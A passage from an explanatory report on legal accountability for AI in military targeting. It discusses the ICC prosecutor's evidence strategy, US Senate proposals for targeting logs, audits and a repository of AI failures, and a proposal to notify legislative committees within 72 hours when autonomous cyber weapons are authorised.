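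The policy may have more effect on evidence. CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse* explains that the office expects to rely on network logs, server records and metadata, which companies often delete routinely. The office may ask a company to preserve them voluntarily, or ask a member state to compel it. Destroying evidence to frustrate an investigation is an offence, whatever the motive. The office also admits that it lacks some of the technical expertise it needs and will have to borrow or hire specialists.

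The ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2025) adds in the final text that it may contact companies or their employees directly to put them "on notice" of their alleged involvement in crimes. Such notice would make it much harder for an executive to claim ignorance if the company kept supplying the same unit.

### Proposals for logs and disclosure

Since outsiders can rarely obtain records after a strike, some American lawmakers want to require the military to create and keep them beforehand. Just Security's July 2026 survey of Senate bills found several such proposals. Mark Kelly's would require the military to retain records of targeting decisions, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of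 engagements. That would help with the problem of many hands, although a commander can be accountable for an attack without having intended a crime.

Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but would allow exceptions if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. To apply that condition, the Pentagon would have to measure how often those operators make mistakes, which would give courts a figure they now lack.

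Parts of these proposals entered the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which would create a repository of AI failures. The House version called for rules on auditability that would also cover software that recommends targets. As of July, the two chambers had not agreed on a common text. Just Security criticises the proposals because they give little detail on which records investigators would need to reconstruct a decision and do not address investigations after a strike. A repository of technical failures could also miss the most important cases, because the military might not count the result as a system failure if the software worked as designed and an analyst approved its recommendation in 20 seconds.

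A more specific rule, written with prosecutors in mind, would require the system to save what the screen displayed, which version was running, who was logged in and what that person opened, and to keep a copy outside the unit's control.

Malik and colleagues propose early disclosure to legislators instead. A government that authorised an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with access to secrets. The government would confirm that it had assessed proportionality, and would describe the targets and the foreseeable harm. The committee could then question the technical reviewers in private. Malik and colleagues examined six oversight bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and India, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws granting these committees access to secrets often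 exclude current operations.

The notice would record that named officials claimed to have considered the danger to civilians by a certain date, although it would not go to a prosecutor. Less formal questioning could also help. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Public answers under oath could later serve as evidence of what those officials knew. A court would probably never see answers given in a classified briefing, though they would inform the committee.
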